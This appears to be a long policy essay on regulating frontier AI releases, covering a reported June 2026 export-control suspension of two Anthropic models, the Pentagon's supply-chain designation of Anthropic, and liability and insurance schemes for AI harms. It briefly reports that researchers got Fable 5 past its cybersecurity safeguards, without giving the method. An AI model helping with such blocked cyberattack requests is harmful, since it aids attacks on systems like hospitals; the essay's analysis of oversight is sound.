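A developer's location also affects what a regulator can do. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can threaten an American developer that earns billions in Europe, but has much less leverage over one that publishes weights and has no European customers or property. Chinese regulators can have a foreign service that breaks their rules blocked within China. Neither approach protects a hospital from an attacker in another country who has downloaded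 the model there.

A developer can also avoid a local rule by leaving a country out of its launch. Leaving out Europe would deprive European users of the model without making European patients much safer, because an attacker could still use it from elsewhere. A developer cannot avoid its home country's law this way, because officials there have jurisdiction over its staff, offices and computers, so American law affects far more people than can vote in American elections.

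### Whether a veto protects incumbents

Large companies can usually afford regulation better than small ones. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes the center's director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, warning that even voluntary reviews could come to favour established developers. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a harsher criticism after Amodei's November essay, arguing that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

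The usual answer is to exempt small developers. According to BestHub, a website for software developers, Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. If those figures are right, very few start-ups would need approval. Khan accepts that narrow rules are easier on small companies, but says the tests are like a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier group.

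The cost of getting a regulator's approval would probably matter less than the delay. A company that spends $1 billion on research can pay for safety tests. But a newcomer with a single model earns nothing from it during a three-month review, while Google can keep selling its existing models. A firm deadline for the regulator would therefore help new companies most.

The companies could also gain an advantage through the tests. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods with frontier developers and rely partly on their measurements. Khan thinks this could give the developers more lasting influence than the wording of the law, because whoever designs the test decides what counts as dangerous. She would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to check them, and keep the final say over them. These precautions seem worth having even if the regulator has no veto, and they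 are essential if it does.

The objection is hardest to answer for open weights. A company that sells access to its models loses customers when somebody else gives away a good one. If a regulator blocked a free model because nobody could recall it once it was released, the block might be justified and still be very profitable for companies that sell access. Officials would need public evidence of the danger, and the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

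### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei's June essay raises two old objections to his own proposal. The first, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too established to control easily. Amodei thinks these were good reasons to require only transparency in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks are now clear enough for officials to target.

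That is more convincing for some risks than for others. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a computer system. But Khan reports that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how close AI systems are to improving themselves without human help, though CAISI would be responsible for both. Even choosing which models to test is difficult. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls the definition of a "covered frontier model" the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

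Vague terms can hold up a law for years. In 2022, Congress passed an act on reporting cyberattacks. Khan notes that four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A regulator with a veto over undefined "severe risks" would either hesitate to use it or have far too much discretion.

Staffing is a more practical problem. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for the developers, which pay much more than the government. CAISI would have to hire some of them, and they might hope to return to the industry later. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before they go back. She also points out that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could test their models itself instead of building an industry of private assessors.

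Even five companies could submit more models than a small office can evaluate. If CAISI had two teams that each needed 45 days per model, it could finish about 16 evaluations a year. If five developers each submitted four models, about four would go unevaluated, and under OpenAI's plan the companies could release them untested. A developer might benefit from submitting its models when the office was busiest.

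If the law instead kept an untested model off the market indefinitely, CAISI could block a release by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason that the developer could challenge. The limited extension Khan suggests seems better, especially if CAISI had to explain the delay and a court could end it. A legislature could also allow automatic release for models on the developer's own servers but not for open weights, because a mistaken release of weights could not be undone.

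### Whether restraint helps a less careful rival

A national regulator can partly solve the problem of careless rivals by applying the same rule to every developer in the country. Anthropic would not have to fear being overtaken by Google during a compulsory wait if Google had to wait too. Developers in countries with no such rule are a harder problem, and in American debates the example is nearly always a Chinese developer.

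*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, whereas the objection assumes they would continue at the same speed. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, so weaker American models would give them less to learn from. Any methods they stole would also be less advanced.

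ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of recent models to learn from, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

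These estimates weaken the objection but do not refute it. ChinaTalk mentions that Chinese companies also use published research and smuggled chips, and that spies can steal secrets or weights. Delaying public releases would not prevent any of this. The argument is also weaker for a long delay than for a short one, because a Chinese developer that caught up would no longer need American models to learn from.

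A temporary lead can still help people at risk. Suppose an American regulator blocked the general release of a model that could break into hospital systems, but let the companies that maintain hospital software use it. If a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model six months later, those companies would have had six months to find and repair flaws in their software. Without that access, the delay would have done little to make hospitals safer.

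## When a government's power over releases is itself arbitrary

No American statute creates a licence for AI models, but in June 2026 the US government used only a letter to one company to have two models taken off the market worldwide for more than two weeks. The company could no longer decide alone whether to offer them, but the official who now decided had published no rule for doing so.

### From launch to withdrawal

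Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that included smaller AI systems to block risky cybersecurity requests, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 fulfill some of these requests anyway, and the government learned of their report.

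At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations risked criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

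Lutnick partially relented on June 26, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

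The two sides agree on these dates but not on why the order was necessary. The government never published a full account. The closest to one came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his position. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, that the result amounted to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Semafor reported another worry, that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China.

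Anthropic's account is very different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick's letter did not cover. If so, the order protected very little. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this would be better evidence if CAISI had published the finding.

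### An export law applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It usually publishes rules specifying which goods need a licence and for which countries. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one nearly as broad as the Anthropic directive.

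Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as sending it to the foreigner's home country.

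The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation fits the order poorly. The regulation deals with military intelligence in a few countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer, and Lutnick named no military use. It is also doubtful that chatbot users receive any technology, since they send text and get text back without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

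The government has two possible replies. The first is that access can transfer some of a model's capabilities, since Chinese developers have trained their own models on the answers of American ones, as Anthropic has complained. The second is that an answer that helps somebody build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. For these reasons, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the government's authority plausible on its face. The second reply would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, since most people don't use chatbots to build hacking tools.

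The weights are the clearest example of technology the law covers, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

### What a court could have done

A court would normally ask whether an agency had given adequate reasons, as the Supreme Court did with airbags in *State Farm*, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the export law from that review. A company can still claim that officials acted outside their legal powers, but it will nearly always lose.

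The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how narrow this route is. The Commerce Department had put a textile company in Xinjiang on a list of foreign firms that may not receive American exports, because it believed the company used forced labour. The company argued that the section of the law creating the list mentions weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court said it could intervene only if officials had plainly exceeded their powers and broken a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", so an ordinary misreading of the law was not enough. It repeated its earlier description of such claims as "a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt, and noted that judges owe the government extra deference on national security.

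The court also doubted that it could hear a complaint that Commerce had broken its own regulations. That would be a serious problem for anyone challenging the June order, because the claim that Commerce misused the military-intelligence regulation is a complaint of this type. A better argument might rest on the statute. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that the law requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Lutnick could answer that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait.

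Anthropic did not join the one lawsuit that soon followed. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 because some of its developers were Canadians who had lost access to the model they built on, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a judge had at most seven days to stop it. Even a court with full powers of review does little to deter an official who expects to settle a dispute within a few weeks.

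These weaknesses predate the dispute over AI. Moloney (2025), who defends the department's expertise, had already written that its listings of foreign companies often lack transparency, take a long time and receive little scrutiny from judges.

### The case for acting first

The government had reasonable grounds for concern, though it did not state them. In April Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked adequate safeguards. In June it sold the public a model as capable as Mythos 5, relying on new safeguards. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the model should not be on general sale if those safeguards failed. An official who heard of a failure from one of Anthropic's biggest investors could reasonably take the warning seriously, especially as Anthropic had admitted that someone would probably find a way around all the safeguards eventually.

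Waiting for certainty can also be dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide which models to control. Officials can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can control any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence assumes the first approach. Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, thinks critics underrate the second, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But a mistaken suspension can end within weeks, as this one did.

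Secrecy can also be justified. Publishing the method of getting past the safeguards would have given it to attackers, and details of foreign access might have revealed how American intelligence had learned of it. Congress had also given officials no law written for such cases. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass later pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns in only two weeks.

These arguments justify a quick and partly secret suspension better than they justify Lutnick's order. He could have kept the method confidential while telling developers what kind of failure leads to a ban. Fear of China does not explain why he also cut off allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to models it was testing. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, told the Wall Street Journal that the information in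 question was much more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Critics also suspect that politics played a part. The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale despite being vulnerable to the same technique. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and had fallen out with Anthropic in February, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove a political motive, since Amazon's report was about Fable 5 and perhaps nobody had sent officials one about GPT-5.5. But without published reasons or a common test, outsiders could not tell whether the order was motivated by security or by a grudge.

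### Five questions for the Commerce Department

Of the American checks on frontier developers, the June order most clearly had force. In one evening it took two models off the market, including one that Anthropic offered to hundreds of millions of people. It would have done much less to restrict a model whose weights had already been published.

A statute and a regulation already existed, but neither let a developer predict which ability, or which flaw in its safeguards, would lead to a ban. The Cato Institute complains in its essay that no one saw the order coming, although Anthropic had spent weeks discussing its safeguards with officials. Lovett would therefore regard the power as arbitrary, because no known rule reliably controlled how Lutnick used it.

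Lutnick also did not publish his reasons. The public learned of the order from Anthropic and could read the letter only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The government didn't publish reasons for lifting the order either, so people who had feared Fable 5 in June had no official explanation of why it was safe in July. Anthropic described a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Axios found it unclear how the government's concerns had been met.

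Commerce was more independent of Anthropic than the company's board and outside evaluators were, because it did not rely on Anthropic for money or appointments. But a body with a veto needs an independent check of its own, and the courts could barely review Commerce's decisions. Anthropic could contest those decisions by negotiating, which it did daily, and its customers could bring a lawsuit they would probably lose. A hospital patient could do nothing, whether she feared the model or hoped it would help someone repair her hospital's software.

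The patient may still have been safer after June 12, because Fable 5 could then stay on sale only if both Anthropic and Lutnick accepted it. Before that, she had depended on Anthropic's judgement alone. On Pettit's account, Lutnick's power gave her a second master, even if he and Anthropic both decided wisely.

A Commerce Secretary, unlike a company, answers to an elected president. This gives American citizens some control over him, which a patient in Lisbon lacks. But voters in an election judge everything a government has done in four years, so their vote is a weak protection against one secret letter. This is why Pettit also wants general laws and independent courts.

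### When the White House asks

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary reviews. Under the order, developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners received them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The R Street Institute says an earlier plan allowed 90 days, until industry leaders objected that this would slow them down against China. R Street argues that Lutnick's letter created the compulsory licensing that the order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary reviews. This argument has some support, since Lutnick announced on June 30 that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

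The White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied and released the model to those partners on June 26. It said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

A request is voluntary if the other party can refuse without being punished for it. Pettit counts a credible threat as interference, and a threat can be credible without being stated. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had just lost its two best models because of a letter and, if Sacks is right, that Anthropic had first refused a request. In April, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies Mythos Preview, Anthropic could treat this as an opinion because nobody had yet used export controls in this way. By late June, a similar opinion would have been much harder to ignore.

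OpenAI may still have agreed willingly, because it shared the government's worries about cyberattacks or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. Even a company that agrees for such reasons is like the worker who can speak freely because her employer happens to allow it. The government's role in the GPT-5.6 release therefore falls somewhere between advice and a veto, and only the White House knows how it would have responded to a refusal.

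Anthropic's promises raise the same difficulty. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement in exchange for commitments to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and significant computing power. The company says some of this continued existing work, and much of it seems sensible. But no regulation lists these things as conditions for a licence. An official who can block a product without a standard can ask for almost anything in return for allowing it, including things unrelated to safety.

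A legislature could make it easier for developers to decline voluntary review by forbidding officials to use other powers against those that do. Without such a rule, doubts about whether review is voluntary are likely to persist. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted at the end of July that it was still uncertain whether the reviews would really be optional. The administration kept its finished framework secret, which left the question unresolved.

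### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

Judges have looked more closely at another attempt to pressure Anthropic, this one over the terms on which it supplies its models. Those terms are as much a part of a deployment decision as the release date.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on February 27 that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth then formally declared it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to stop using Claude and barred contractors from using it in defence work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the two statutes he relied on,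 which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

In August a federal court in California set aside one supply chain risk designation. The statute behind it defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm commentary critical of the government.

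On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this was manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges, but considered them irrelevant. It excused the lack of a proper hearing beforehand because the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran had begun within days. It also found that failed contract negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

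The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in knowing that the tools it relies on will work, and any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose conditions it dislikes. The designation goes further than cancelling an order, because it also controls what other companies use when they work for the Pentagon. The majority's reading could cover nearly every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If so, the statute lets the Pentagon choose which developer to punish.

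The litigation gave Anthropic much more than an export-control challenge would have. The government had to put its findings before judges, and one court decided that the government's explanation concealed retaliation. But the ruling did not free the company, because the government could still rely on the second statute.

### Conditions for a veto that is not arbitrary

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute. Amodei had made the same argument in his essay that month.

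| Condition | The June order | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory standard | No published test for AI models | Congress names the dangers and the level of proof |
| Notice | The two sides' accounts differ | Officials show the developer their evidence and hear its reply |
| Published reasons | None | Officials publish a summary whenever they block or unblock a model |
| Deadline | "Until further notice" | The block ends automatically unless officials justify renewing it |
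| Appeal | Very limited review | A court examines the evidence quickly, in private if necessary |
| Equal treatment | One company | Officials test similar models in the same way |
| Emergency procedure | Everything happened under emergency conditions | A short suspension comes first and a full review follows |

The standard for restricting a release is the hardest part of the law to write. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that there is no public rule about which results lead to which restrictions. Congress would have to choose between the two approaches he describes, asking whether a model adds to what attackers can already do or checking it for a dangerous ability. The first seems right for a model on the developer's own servers, because officials can still act if the answer changes. With open weights, officials get only one chance, so a law could let them block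 publication on weaker evidence. The first approach also takes more expertise, because it means comparing the model with everything else available, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have enough.

Equal treatment also depends on comparing the model with others. If officials suspend one model for an ability that five others share, they should either suspend the others or explain the difference. A good explanation might be that the suspended model is much easier to misuse. If a foreign model they cannot block also has the ability, they should have to explain what the suspension would achieve.

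An emergency procedure would address the government's best argument, that some dangers cannot wait for a hearing. The law could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately for 14 days, on evidence shown in confidence to the developer and a judge, and require the judge's approval for any longer suspension. It would also have to stop officials from starting a new 14 days on the same evidence. In June, the 14 days would have ended on the 26th, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to approved users, so he would have had to justify only the last four days of the block on Fable 5 to the judge. This limit would have hindered the government little if its case was as strong as Sacks maintained.

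Critics of this kind of procedure can object that rich developers would fight every decision and that officials would become timid. The short suspension reduces the first problem, because a lawsuit could not delay it. The second problem is real, since a government that fears losing in court may leave a dangerous model on sale. People at risk, as well as developers, should therefore be able to appeal, including against a decision to leave a model on the market or let it return. They cannot all see secret evidence, but an independent advocate with a security clearance could see it and argue for them.

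Even a well-designed veto would do little to remove arbitrary power if officials could bypass it by sending another letter under the export law. Anthropic won its case in California but was still barred from defence work because the Pentagon could rely on a second statute. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to block a model's general release, or attach the same conditions to the older powers.

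## Liability for harm after release

A developer that is free to release a model may still have to pay for the harm the model causes. Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, leaves the release decision with the developer. But it gives a company that would otherwise think mainly about its customers a financial reason to consider other people the model could harm, such as hospital patients.

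Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, should mostly be a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper powers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for others.

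### What a victim must prove

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. To win such a claim against an AI developer, the victim must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. Judges sometimes define carelessness with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. For example, a developer is negligent if it omits a $1 million safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of a $200 million loss, because the expected loss is $2 million.

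Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares frontier AI development to two of them, keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. The difference between strict liability and negligence matters most when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and some danger remains. Negligence law then leaves the victims to bear the loss, so the developer can ignore the remaining danger when deciding whether to release the model.

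Product liability usually falls between the two. The victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. In many American states, she must also show that the maker could have used a safer design.

| Basis of the claim | What a hospital patient would have to prove after a cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer skipped a reasonable precaution, and this led to her injury |
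| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect led to her injury |
| Strict liability | The law covers this kind of activity, and the activity led to her injury |

All three require her to prove causation, which may be the hardest part. She would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that he would probably have failed without it. In an American court she would usually also have to show that the developer could have foreseen such a crime.

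### A release worth $80 million

Suppose a developer expects to earn $80 million by releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $200 million. If the developer must pay for all of that harm, it expects to lose $120 million on the release, so it holds the model back.

Now suppose victims can collect only $5 billion, because the developer has nothing more. Its expected payment falls to $50 million, and it releases the model for an expected gain of $30 million. The danger to the public is unchanged, but if the disaster happens, $15 billion of what the developer owes victims will go unpaid. The developer would withhold the model only if victims could collect more than $8 billion.

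Weak evidence can have the same effect as a shortage of money. If the developer could pay in full but its victims had only a one-in-four chance of proving their case, its expected payment would again be $50 million.

The limit also discourages precautions. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%.

| Amount victims can collect | Safeguard | Expected payment | Expected profit |
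|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No | $200 million | −$120 million |
| $20 billion | Yes | $20 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | No | $50 million | $30 million |
| $5 billion | Yes | $5 million | $25 million |

With full liability, the developer buys the safeguard and releases a safer model. If its liability is limited to $5 billion, it makes more money by releasing the model without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent $180 million of expected harm.

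Once the possible harm from a release exceeds what a company can pay, greater harm would not increase what the company pays, and that limit varies by company. Anthropic could have paid for a $20 billion disaster out of its cash and short-term investments, but a small company that publishes open weights probably could not. Weil's example in Noema is a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt any developer. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, and at that rate a million deaths would cost over $13 trillion.

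Full liability can also block releases that would do more good than harm. If the model in the example were worth $150 million more to its users than they paid for it, the total benefit of $230 million would exceed the expected harm. The developer would still hold it back, because it pays for the harm but does not receive the users' share of the benefit.

### Insurance and industry pools

A legislature could require developers to insure themselves before they release a dangerous model. An insurer that covered the whole $20 billion would charge at least $200 million, and the developer would have to pay that before the release instead of betting that it would never be held liable. If the insurer judged the safeguard effective and lowered the premium to about $20 million, the developer would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

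*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the precedent of nuclear power and proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would have a fixed limit. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for instance, its suppliers. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and even lobby for stricter regulation, because insurers would lose money in a disaster.

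Under American law, nuclear operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. This brings the total available to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

A similar pool of AI developers would compensate more victims but might not make anyone more careful. Suppose five developers share the cost of any disaster equally, each paying up to $4 billion. Victims could collect the full $20 billion, but a developer whose model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster would expect to pay only $40 million, so it would release the model. The other four would have a strong interest in stopping it. American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island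 accident in 1979, but AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do and might use such inspections to delay a rival's model.

The more basic objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.1%. Insurers set car premiums from millions of past accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks. An insurer that underestimates the risk will win the business but may be unable to pay claims, while one that overestimates it could keep a safe model off the market. If insurance is compulsory, an insurer can in effect veto a release by refusing coverage, and it may not have to give the developer reasons or a chance to appeal.

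Trout also proposes, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that the government insure developers against risks too large for any private insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents collectively predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research, with more public money going to projects that many developers supported. The scheme would give developers a reason to become safer even where no court could make them pay for harm afterwards. However, a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in fees at stake might care little about the survey's rewards, and everyone in the industry may be too optimistic about the risks.

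### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two shortcomings in current American law: it relies on provable negligence, and it tightly limits punitive damages, which courts order on top of compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct. Weil wants courts to award these damages after smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, so that developers pay in advance for "uninsurable" risks, those so large that nobody could pay for the harm if it happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for the amount developers expect to pay to roughly match the harm they expect to cause.

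The developer with $5 billion expects to cause $200 million of harm in a disaster but to pay for only $50 million of it, which leaves $150 million uncovered. Suppose its model also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with $100 million in damage. If a court would add $1.5 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer would expect to pay 10% of that, or $150 million, which would close the gap. The developer could afford the award and would hold the model back to avoid the risk of paying it.

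This is an ingenious answer to the problem of limited assets, but a court would find it hard to apply. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right award would be $150 million, so a jury would have to rely on disputed expert opinion to choose between amounts that differ tenfold. The US Supreme Court is also suspicious of large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which is unrelated to the airbag case, it held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 15 times the compensation.

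Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster much less likely. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore set higher punitive damages where preventing the smaller harm would also substantially reduce the larger risk. A developer could also hide its accidents, because admitting one might cost it a billion dollars. Courts would need strict reporting duties to make the scheme work, and Europe's experience with incident reports is not encouraging.

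Some dangers may give no warning, and Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles these badly. He also accepts that it cannot make a developer pay for pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care. He has since proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

### Europe's new product rules

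European law is about to make product claims against AI developers easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market from that date on. Someone harmed by a model released earlier would have to rely on the 1985 directive it replaces, which did not mention software.

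A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
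- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
- The developer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

The developer may rebut each presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That defence could matter a good deal for frontier models, because developers often discover what these models can do only after release.

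The directive also bars courts from reducing a developer's liability on the grounds that a third party, such as a criminal, contributed to the damage. This would help a patient in Lisbon whose hospital was attacked, but she would still have to convince a court that a model is defective if it helps criminals. No court has yet interpreted the directive on this point.

The directive also leaves out many losses from cyberattacks. Only individuals can claim, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use for work, so the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist, but a company that publishes weights as part of its business may still be liable. If a liable company is insolvent,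 member states may set up a compensation scheme for its victims but do not have to.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have covered some of the gaps. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hospital that wants to sue a developer for carelessness must therefore rely on the law of its own country.

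### American cases about chatbots

The American cases mostly concern what a chatbot told a user. In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Other families can cite the ruling, but no appeals court has reviewed it.

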